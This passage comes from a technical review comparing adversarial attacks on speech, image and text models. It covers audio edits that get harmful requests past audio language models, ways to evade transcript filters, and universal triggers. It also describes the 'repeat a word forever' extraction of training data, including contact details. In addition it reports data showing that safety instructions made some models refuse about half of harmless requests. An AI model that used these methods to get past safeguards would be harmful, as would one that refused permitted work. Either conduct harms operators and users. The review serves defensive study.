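The safety instruction worked much better against edits, reducing their success rate to 2.2%, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. In the earlier benchmark, Cheng and colleagues placed a spoken safety instruction before each recording. This lowered the rate of harmful answers on every model they tested, but they describe the remaining rates as worryingly high.

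The written instruction increased refusals of harmless requests more in some models than in others. For MiDashengLM, it reduced the success rate of signal edits from 37% to 7% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 14%. For Audio Flamingo 3, it reduced the success rate from 62% to 1% but raised these refusals from 6% to 53%. A developer would need to measure both effects on its own model before relying on such an instruction.

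Another option is to transcribe each recording and check the text for harmful requests. Whisper transcribed the edited recordings almost perfectly, so a text filter would receive nearly the same words in all 20 attempts, and the edits should do little to get a request past it. Feng and colleagues did not test this. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for edits that spoil the transcript but leave the request intelligible to the audio language model.

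## Comparable edits on images

Most audio edits have a counterpart on images, though no match is exact. In 2017, two years before the experiments with reversed commands, researchers showed that slightly rotating or shifting a photograph can fool an image classifier, a model that gives a picture one label from a fixed list.

| Audio edit | Closest image edit | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
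| Delay of a few milliseconds | Shift of a few pixels | The magnitude spectrum hides part of a delay, but most image networks work from pixels |
| Change of speed | Rescaling | Speed changes the number of frames, while software resizes most pictures to a fixed size |
| Reversing or reordering slices | Turning or shuffling square patches | Reordered speech may have a different correct transcript, while a rearranged photograph often keeps its label |
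| Learned sound before the speech | Adversarial patch | The patch covers part of the picture, but the sound covers none of the speech |
| Adversarial noise on speech | Adversarial noise on pixels | A chosen transcript needs many correct outputs, a chosen label only one |

A spectrogram is a picture of sound, in which a delay is a shift to the right and a change of pitch is roughly a shift up or down. Rotation has no such equivalent in audio, since rotating a spectrogram would make a steady tone slide in pitch. The effect of repeating audio is also hard to reproduce with images. Tiling a photograph with copies of itself still leaves a classifier with one label to choose, so its output cannot loop as a transcript can.

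### Turning and shifting photographs

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated each picture by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about 10% of its size. An edit consists of three numbers, the angle $\theta$ and the shifts $\delta u$ and $\delta v$, which move the pixel at $(u,v)$ to

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\delta u\\\delta v\end{pmatrix}.$$

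The researchers compared several ways of choosing the angle and the two shifts. The grid search tested all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The gradient search took 200 steps from a random start. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary classifiers on three image datasets.

| Images | Unedited | One random edit | Worst of 10 random edits | Gradient search | Grid search |
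|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

On photographs, using 200 gradient steps to choose a rotation and shift did about as much damage as picking one at random. The classifier's loss had many small peaks when plotted against angle and shift, and a search that climbs the nearest peak usually misses the highest. With pixel noise, gradient searches tend to find peaks of similar height, so the starting point matters less.

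Gradient searches may be as unreliable for audio edits as they are for image rotations. Speed and pitch can change smoothly, unlike the position of a cut, but the loss may be just as uneven. A failed gradient search therefore doesn't show that a recogniser is safe from such edits.

As with harmful requests, some photographs are much easier to attack than others. One random edit lowered ImageNet accuracy by about a sixth. If every correctly classified photograph had the same one-in-six chance of failing, ten independent edits would reduce accuracy to about 12%, far below the measured 47.8%.

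Cropping does not explain the errors. When wide black borders kept the edits from removing any of the picture, the grid search still lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4%.

Training a model on randomly rotated and shifted images helped a lot on the two simpler datasets, but on ImageNet it raised accuracy under grid search only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random edits of each image raised it to 52.8%. Adding a vote over its predictions for several random versions of each image brought accuracy to 56%.

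Training an image classifier against pixel noise did not protect it against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, this training made the classifier more vulnerable to them, and accuracy was 1.2% when a grid search chose the worst rotation and shift for each image. A speech recogniser trained to resist adversarial noise could likewise remain vulnerable to cuts and changes of speed.

### A shift of one pixel

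Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested a much smaller edit. They applied a fixed one-pixel change to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, without searching for the worst one, and counted how often the classifier's top label changed. When they first shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background, the label changed up to 30% of the time. With the random crops normally used in training, it changed 5% to 14% of the time for the networks in their comparison table.

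Shifting a picture can change the label these networks give it because, although they apply the same filters at every position, they discard some positions between layers. Suppose a filter outputs 1 where it finds an eye and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer keeps only the even-numbered positions. Moving the eye from position 4 to position 5 then removes the 1 from what the next layer keeps. One of the networks reduces each side of the picture by a factor of 60 in total, so its design guarantees an unchanged output for only one shift in 3,600.

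The audio counterpart is DeepSpeech's frame step, since adversarial noise survived a delay of a whole step but not of half a step.

Azulay and Weiss found that training taught networks to ignore shifts mainly in pictures like those in the training data. Nearly all the ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the face in the middle. A one-pixel shift hardly ever changed the network's label for the most typical photographs, but changed it almost 30% of the time for unusual ones.

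Blurring the network's internal values before discarding positions reduced the problem, but the label still changed about 15% of the time for shrunken photographs. A small network that discarded no positions was unaffected by shifts, but this design needs too much computation for large pictures. Shifman and Weiss (2024) report in *Lost in Translation* that modern networks still handle small, realistic changes poorly.

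### Patches and prepended sounds

An adversarial patch is a small picture that makes a classifier output a chosen label when it appears anywhere in a scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed the patch $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log P\big(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\right].$$

$A$ resizes or rotates the patch by $t$ and pastes it into photograph $x$ at location $l$, and $\hat y$ is the chosen label. The average covers many photographs, locations and angles, so the patch can't depend on any one of them.

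In one well-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also pasted patches of various sizes into test photographs, using 400 photographs per size, and found that learned patches worked far better than an ordinary picture of a toaster. The ordinary picture is an important control because a toaster in the scene could justify the label.

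The sound that mutes Whisper comes from nearly the same calculation as the patch, since maximising a product of probabilities over recordings also maximises the sum of their logarithms. The attacker's task is easier in one respect, because the sound always starts at sample 0 of an edited file, while the patch has to work wherever it appears in an image.

Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier has to pick one label even when the photograph contains several objects, so the patch only has to be more conspicuous to the network than anything else in it. They expected that a model that labels each object separately would label the patch a toaster and still detect the banana, but they did not test this.

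Muting a speech recogniser, like changing an image classifier's label, requires control of only one output, because the transcript is empty if the first token is the end token. Making a recogniser write a long phrase requires many correct tokens, and Lu and colleagues rarely achieved this by prepending sounds.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested how often such models change their answers after 27 small edits to each picture. Shifts, padding and cropping were up to 16 pixels, rotations were 30 degrees either way, and rescaling reduced the picture to 90% of its size. The other edits added short red text, such as "Answer 'No'", near the middle of the picture.

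The table gives the share of pictures for which at least one version changed the answer. The questions come from NaturalBench, a collection that is easy for people but hard for models.

| Edit | Versions per picture | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 8 | 19% | 17% | 17% |
| Padding or cropping | 8 | 18% | 17% | 17% |
| Rotation | 2 | 15% | 16% | 17% |
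| Rescaling | 1 | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Rescaling with a border | 2 | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Written text | 6 | 92% | 41% | 25% |
| Any of these | 27 | 93% | 49% | 36% |

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified two monarch butterflies in a picture, but its answer changed when the picture moved two pixels to the left. A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer only 8% of the time on average. The higher figure in the table counts eight attempts, so comparing it with the one-pixel results of 2018 would be misleading.

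Not all of the changed answers are errors, because a wrong answer can become right and a rotation may change the correct answer to the questions that ask about direction. Commercial models can also give different answers to the same request, and sending each unedited picture eight times would show how much of the instability comes from this variation.

Written text had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o, but adding it is closer to giving the model a new instruction than to distorting its input. One of the six texts was an instruction to answer "I don't know", and following that instruction alone would change nearly every answer. The text "Answer 'No'" lowered accuracy from 73% to 52% on questions whose correct answer was yes and raised it from 81% to 92% on those whose correct answer was no.

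This test used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. A newer study, *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), tested six vision-language models on characters in different sizes. They did almost perfectly on printed and handwritten English letters but much worse on Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets. On rotated images, they did well with photographs and worst with symbolic sketches. As in the 2018 experiments, the edits hurt performance least on familiar pictures.

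The 2026 study also found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image encoder seems to represent a rotated picture as the same one, but that the language model attached to it loses this information. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the reverse in audio language models. The encoders grouped recordings by edit, and the later layers of the more robust models regrouped them by meaning. The two studies measured different things, so this may not be a real difference between sound and images.

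### What is different about speech

Success rates for image and audio edits are hard to compare because the outputs differ in form. An edit to a photograph either changes the label or doesn't, but a transcript can be wrong in one word or in all of them. Suppose an edit gives each word of a 20-word sentence an independent 5% chance of error. The word error rate is then about 5%, but the chance of at least one error is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

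By the same calculation, an attacker who wants an exact sentence is less likely to get it as the sentence gets longer. If noise produces each of 20 target words correctly 95% of the time, the whole sentence comes out right only 36% of the time. Longer outputs therefore help only attackers who accept any mistake.

Another difference is the fixed step that turns speech into a magnitude spectrum and discards the phase. Azulay and Weiss point out that a classifier using only an image's power spectrum, the square of its magnitude spectrum, would give the same output for any shifted copy. If a shift by $d$ pixels pushes a row of $N$ pixels off one edge and back in at the other, its Fourier transform becomes

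$$X_d(k)=e^{-2\pi i kd/N}X(k),$$

and the factor in front has size one. Turning a square patch upside down, the closest image edit to reversing a slice, also preserves its magnitude spectrum. But a network that receives pixels still gets a very different input.

Discarding phase protects speech models from time shifts only within each frame, and only in part, because a delay pushes some samples out of the frame and brings new ones in. The order of the frames also still matters. Discarding all phase would harm an image classifier more, because phase also records where the parts of an object are.

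Speech also unfolds over time, so an edit can change the length of the input. A recording slowed to half speed has about twice as many frames, whereas a photograph enlarged to twice its size is usually resized to fixed dimensions, such as 224 by 224 pixels, before it reaches the network.

The length of a recording also affects alignment, the matching of sounds to words. Lu and colleagues' control with silence showed that a late start to the speech can cause many errors in an encoder-decoder model without affecting a CTC model. Shifting a photograph can make a classifier choose the wrong label, but the classifier outputs only one label, so the error can't lead to others.

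### Transfer between models

An attacker without access to a commercial model's internals can compute noise on a public model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also fools the commercial one. *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* describes transfer as central to attacks on image models, but reports that most attempts on speech models with noise computed by gradients had failed. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) still describes a lack of transfer as the usual result, and attributes this to most attackers computing the noise on a single model.

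In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why adversarial audio made for one speech recogniser often fails on another. They changed one part at a time of a small recogniser for the spoken numbers one to nine. For each design, they trained five copies with the same data and settings. For each copy, they made noise that caused it to output a chosen wrong number, then tested that noise on the other four.

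| Change to the recogniser or its task | Chosen output transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Learned features instead of fixed spectral features | 60% |
| Convolutions instead of a recurrent network | 88% |
| One label instead of a sequence of characters | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

Replacing the sequence with one label had the largest effect on transfer, which fits the arithmetic above. The fixed spectral features also hindered transfer, perhaps because they discard fine detail that the noise depends on. But the attack had no strict limit on loudness, and the recognisers were far simpler than real ones. On DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at 0% whatever the researchers changed.

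The row for images seems to contradict the rest by suggesting that noise transfers less well on images than on speech, but it tells us little about ordinary image classifiers. The researchers turned each image into a single line of 16,384 pixels and fed it through the speech pipeline, so pixels that had been next to each other ended up far apart.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues instead that the failures may occur because the noise is tuned too closely to one model, and that making the noise more robust may matter more than choosing a model similar to the target. It cites an attack that included random disturbances when computing the noise, which then transferred from the public recogniser Kaldi to the Chinese service iFlytek.

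Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that targeted noise does transfer to a large group of recognisers. These models first learn from unlabelled recordings, for example by predicting hidden stretches of sound, and then learn to transcribe. The researchers computed noise for 85 recordings on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together and used a third model to decide when to stop.

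On six other models pretrained on similar recordings, the targeted success rate was between 50% and 81%. It was about 20% on two models pretrained on different data, and below 8% on four without this kind of pretraining. These rates are one minus the word error rate against the target sentence, so 50% means that roughly half the words matched the target, not that half the recordings produced the full sentence. They can't be compared directly with the 42% for spoken numbers.

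The noise seems to transfer more because of pretraining than because the models take in raw sound without a spectral step. Olivier and colleagues also trained wav2vec 2.0 models without pretraining, and noise from the pretrained models had little effect on them, although both groups take in raw sound. The researchers suggest that pretraining leads different models to learn overlapping features, so noise that disturbs one model's features disturbs the others'.

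Noise that only has to cause errors transfers even more easily, at least between related models. Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser, which means training it further on their own recordings. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed noise on four public models, including two versions of Whisper, and tested it on copies fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The noise was at least 27 decibels quieter than the speech, and they computed it without querying the fine-tuned models.

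The 2026 noise raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Whisper starts by converting audio to a spectrogram, so a fixed spectral step does not prevent this noise from transferring between related models. The sound that muted Whisper tiny failed on larger versions, but it had to produce one particular output on separately trained models, while the 2026 noise only had to cause mistakes on close relatives of the model it was made on.

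Nafez and colleagues reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8% by including such noise in the fine-tuning, but the error rate on unedited speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. An attacker who knows the method can fine-tune a similar model and compute the noise with that model instead. This raised the error rate to between 37% and 49% in tests on Polish and Portuguese.

The evidence on whether edits transfer between recognisers is more limited. *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* says that attacks based on signal processing can transfer, which is plausible because they target steps that many recognisers share. But the search for reversed commands ran separately on each recogniser, and the transfer rates for edited words were only estimates.

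Rosenfeld and colleagues compared five open vision-language models by which images kept the same answer under every edit. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. An image that is fragile for one model is therefore somewhat more likely to be fragile for another, but an attacker would still have to test it on the target model.

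## Comparable edits on text

An attacker can change a sound sample or a pixel by an amount too small to notice, but a character in a text either changes or stays the same. A careful reader can therefore see nearly every edit. (One exception is swapping a letter for an identical-looking one from another alphabet.)

A listening test of edited audio mostly measures whether people can still make out the words. Readers can make out every letter of an edited text, so researchers have to check instead whether it still means the same, which is more a matter of judgement. Readers can also go back over a difficult sentence, while most listeners hear speech only once.

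### One misspelt word

A language model does not receive letters. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with a number, which selects a vector. Common words usually have a token of their own, while unfamiliar strings break into pieces. *TokSuite* (2025), which measures how the choice of tokeniser affects a model, includes typing errors such as "doctro" for "doctor". With an invented vocabulary, the result might look like this:

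| Text | Tokens | Numbers the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | doctor | 5120 |
| doctro | doc + tro | 871, 2946 |
| doctor, split differently | doc + tor | 871, 3302 |

Swapping two letters can replace one token with two unrelated ones and shift every later token by one place. A small spelling change can therefore alter a model's input sequence much more than a small waveform change usually alters a spectrogram.

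The edit in the last row changes the tokens without changing the text. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares such edits with typing errors, which also change the visible spelling. Splitting a word differently is the closest text equivalent to an inaudible audio edit, but someone typing into a chat window can't normally choose how the software splits words.

### Typing errors and scrambled letters

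Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, edited the letters in texts and gave the edited texts to three translation models. Nematus reads pieces of words, char2char reads single characters, and charCNN builds a vector for each word from its letters. The table gives BLEU scores for German-to-English translation.

| Model | Unedited | Two neighbouring letters swapped | All letters scrambled | One wrong key per word | Human errors |
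|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

Human errors did the least damage, but there were also fewer of them. They came from collections of real mistakes that covered only about 40% of the words in the German test text, while the swaps affected every word of four or more letters.

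Belinkov and Bisk checked that people could still read scrambled text by asking one native German speaker to translate one sentence, which the speaker did without difficulty. They compare this to Saberi and Perrott's finding on reversed speech, which also rested on a single sentence. The German sentence kept the first and last letters of each word in place, so the result is not evidence that people could read the fully scrambled text in the table.

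The researchers also built a model that ignores the order of letters. It represents a word of $n$ letters by the average of their vectors:

$$w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e(c_i).$$

The averaging model gives "stop", "spot", "post" and "tops" the same $w$, much as a slice of audio and its reversal have the same magnitude spectrum. On French, it scored 34.3 with or without scrambled letters, while scrambling reduced charCNN's score from 42.5 to 1.7. Because it ignores letter order, the averaging model scored about eight points lower than charCNN on normal text, and one wrong key in each word still reduced its score to 4.3.

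Training on edited text helped, but mainly against the same kind of edit. A French charCNN model trained on swapped letters scored 42.6 on swaps but 2.7 on fully scrambled words. Training on fully scrambled words raised the score to about 39 on scrambled words and gave about the same on swaps, but only 3.1 on wrong-key typos. Training on a mixture of scrambling, wrong-key typos and human errors kept every score above 31, but lowered the score on unedited text by about six points. If speech recognisers behave similarly, training them on the harsher audio edit would be better.

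Training on artificial errors did little to prepare these models for human ones. However, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that such training significantly helped a newer model design when the text contained many spelling mistakes.

Large language models handle misspellings better, though not perfectly. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites work in which GPT-4 handled them nearly as well as people. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites another study in which misspellings such as "libarary" significantly reduced the performance of both small and large models. The kind of error may explain some of the disagreement. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generated typos like those people make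 and found that models handled them differently from random errors.

Changing whole words can be just as harmful. *MSCR* (2025) searched for a single word to replace in each mathematics question. The replacements significantly lowered the accuracy of nearly all of the twelve language models tested and made their answers longer. However, replacing or adding a word can change the correct answer. In an example from *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), an attack inserted "twelve blond" into a question about women wearing 4 inch heels, and Zephyr-7B calculated with 12 blondes, as a person might well have done. In a listening test, people would transcribe the extra "twelve", and the edit would count as a failure.

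### Words in the wrong order

Some text models tolerate scrambled sentences well. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) tested models that classify pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It used 100 scrambled versions of each pair, in which no word kept its original position.

RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the original MNLI pairs correctly. For 98.7% of the pairs, it labelled at least one scrambled version correctly. The 98.7% figure is weak evidence, because random guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 independent attempts.

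When RoBERTa got the original pair right, it also got an average of 70.7% of the scrambled versions right. Together with its results on the pairs it originally got wrong, this implies an accuracy of about two thirds on a single random scramble. The model's answers therefore depend on word order, but much less than one might expect.

Two experts labelled 200 scrambled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa had got all 200 right, but only because the researchers had selected pairs it labelled correctly. Half of the pairs were ones RoBERTa had also labelled correctly before they were scrambled. On that half, the better expert scored 65%, not far below the model's 70.7% average for such pairs.

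Sinha and colleagues expected people to struggle with the scrambled pairs, which resemble hidden commands in this respect. A scrambled sentence may have no definite meaning, since the same words can form "dog bites man" or "man bites dog".

Much of the contrast with speech comes from the task. The words in a pair of sentences often suggest the answer in any order, while a speech recogniser has to write words in the order they were spoken. The size of the shuffled pieces also matters. Reordering words or long slices of audio leaves most tokens or frames intact, but scrambling letters destroys the tokens, and shuffling samples within a slice destroys the spectrum.

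*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found the same divide in current models. The researchers shuffled a written chain of reasoning, rather than the question, and asked models to extract the answer to a competition mathematics problem. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% when words were shuffled. Shuffling tokens, which breaks words apart, reduced it to 1.3% for OLMo-3.1-32B and 3.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. The models only had to find an answer already worked out in the text, so the high scores for shuffled words do not show that order is unimportant for reasoning.

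*Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) found that shuffling pieces of words made text harder to predict than shuffling whole words, especially in Balto-Slavic and Uralic languages, whose words tend to split into more pieces. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) reports that scrambling does more harm on some tests than on others. One of the sensitive tests is CoLA, in which models judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

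Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to give uncertain answers to scrambled pairs. The share of pairs for which the model labelled at least one scrambled version correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal text. This suggests that the original model could have learned to recognise scrambled sentences, but its training did not require it to.

### Phrases that work on any text

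The text counterpart of the sound that mutes Whisper is a trigger, a short phrase that changes a model's output for almost any text it is attached to. Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for triggers using the model's gradients in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), although tokens can't change by small steps as audio samples can.

Their search starts with a phrase such as "the the the" in front of many texts. For each position $i$, it calculates $g_i$, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the current token's vector $e_i$. The loss is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Replacing $e_i$ with the vector $e'$ of another token changes the loss by roughly

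$$(e'-e_i)^{\top}g_i .$$

The software computes this estimate for every token in the vocabulary and tests the most promising tokens on the model, because the estimate can be poor when $e'$ is far from $e_i$. It then repeats the process.

Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews lowered a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers excluded words that express a judgement, since adding "terrible" to a review might justify a negative label. They did not do this for sentence pairs. For pairs where the first sentence implies the second, adding "nobody" to the second lowered accuracy from about 89% to below 1%, but "nobody" could change what the sentence means. Adding "championship" lowered accuracy almost as much and is better evidence of an error.

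These single-word triggers also fooled a model the researchers had not used in the search. Triggers meant to produce a specific answer to a question transferred less reliably. One made a model answer "donald trump" to 48.3% of "who" questions, but it succeeded 4% to 22% of the time on three other models. Speech attacks likewise transfer more easily when the output is a single label than when it is a sequence.

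None of these checks involved readers. Most triggers are obvious nonsense, as *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out, so people would notice one more easily than a short hiss. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsense to choosing each word separately and describes later work that generates the whole phrase at once. *Token Constraint Decoding* reports that adding ordinary but unrelated sentences to a prompt can also sharply increase newer models' errors, especially in mathematics.

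### Asking a model to repeat a word

Repetition can make a language model stop following instructions. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked the ChatGPT model gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat "poem" forever. It wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to other text, some of it copied from its training data. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages, some containing people's contact details. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text from a large collection of web data.

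The instruction is clear and anyone can see when the model stops following it, so this experiment doesn't need a test of whether an edit preserves meaning.

The model switched to other text only if the word was a single token. The researchers measured the effect on a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose output probabilities are available. After 250 copies of a single-token word, the probability of another copy dropped rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, that probability stayed above 99% even after several thousand copies.

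Nasr and colleagues suspected that models learn to ignore everything before the special token that separates documents in training data, and that the repeated token has a similar effect. In LLaMA 7B, some internal values for the repeated token did approach those for the token that marks the start of a text.

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this resemblance to a mechanism involving attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in a text, that receive far more attention than their meaning justifies. Sinks seem to help models write fluently by absorbing attention that is not needed elsewhere.

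LLaMA-2's first attention layer identifies the first token indirectly. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the layer tends to favour tokens that differ from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, which leaves a recognisable mark. One or two neurons in the next layer respond to this mark by adding very large values to the token's vector, and later layers then attend heavily to that token.

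A long run of identical tokens produces the same mark. The output of an attention head at position $n$ is a weighted average,

$$o_n=\sum_{j\le n}a_{nj}v_j,\qquad \sum_{j\le n}a_{nj}=1.$$

In this layer, a token's position affects the weights $a_{nj}$ but not the vectors $v_j$. If all the tokens so far are identical, every $v_j$ is the same vector $v$, so $o_n=v$ whatever the weights are, which is also the output for a single token.

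A real prompt also contains other words before the repeats, but their influence shrinks as the repeats increase. If ten ordinary tokens precede the repeats and every token gets equal weight, the ordinary ones contribute 10% of the average after 90 copies and 1% after 990. Yona and colleagues prove that the last copy becomes indistinguishable from a lone token as the number of copies grows. The model then treats many of the copies as first tokens, and its output goes wrong.

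This could also explain why words of several tokens are safer, since averaging two alternating vectors gives a mixture that neither token produces alone. But the rule may have exceptions, because Yona and colleagues found groups of tokens that trigger the same attention head. Even a pair of different tokens from one group, such as "Sch Com", produced unusually large values. A filter that checks only for exact repetition would miss such inputs.

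The number of copies needed varied between models:

| Model | Copies needed | Neurons identified |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,000 | 2 |

Switching off these neurons greatly reduced the large values, which is good evidence that the neurons cause them. The researchers also wrote a patch that keeps a sink neuron at its normal value for every token after the first. The patch changed scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points, but the only evidence that it stops a model from switching to other text is a few examples.

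Parts of the explanation also apply only to certain models and words. The first layer's preference for other tokens appeared only in LLaMA-2, and some words, such as "dust", created no sink there. It is still unclear why the models then output training data.

More recent work suggests that repetition can cause failures in other ways. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), five Llama and Qwen models failed to count copies of a word. Their attention was spread over the list about as evenly as in a condition where they succeeded, so the researchers ruled out attention sinks as the cause. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) links the effect of a repeated passage to where in the prompt the model has to retrieve information, but does not attribute the effect to attention sinks.

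### Could repeated sound have the same effect?

The repeated-token mechanism probably does not cause most loops in speech recognisers, because the model in the ChatGPT experiment had the opposite problem and stopped repeating too early.

Whisper also differs from these language models by adding position information to the encoded sound before the first attention layer. Identical sounds at different times therefore have different vectors $v_j$, so the averaging argument does not apply exactly.

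A repeated slice of speech is also more like a word of many tokens than a single token, because a half-second slice fills 25 positions in Whisper's encoder. A steady hum or digital silence would be a closer match for one repeated token. Twenty seconds of either fills 1,000 positions, about as many as LLaMA-2 needed. But Whisper often receives long silences as padding, so its training should have prepared it for them.

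Loops in a language model's output are a better comparison. When char2char translated the scrambled German sentence, it repeated a phrase about "the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten". It probably could extract little from the input and relied on the words it had already written, as looping recognisers seem to do. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) finds that loops following natural text and loops prompted by repeated examples involve different internal processes, so loops in recognisers may also have more than one cause.

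The mechanism is more plausible in audio language models that pass encoded sound to an ordinary language model. If a long, steady sound gives the language model nearly identical vectors, it might create false attention sinks. No published study seems to have tested this. Researchers could play steady sounds of increasing length to such a model, look for neurons that respond as they do to the first token, and switch them off. If this removed the model's errors and switching off other neurons did not, the same mechanism would be at work.
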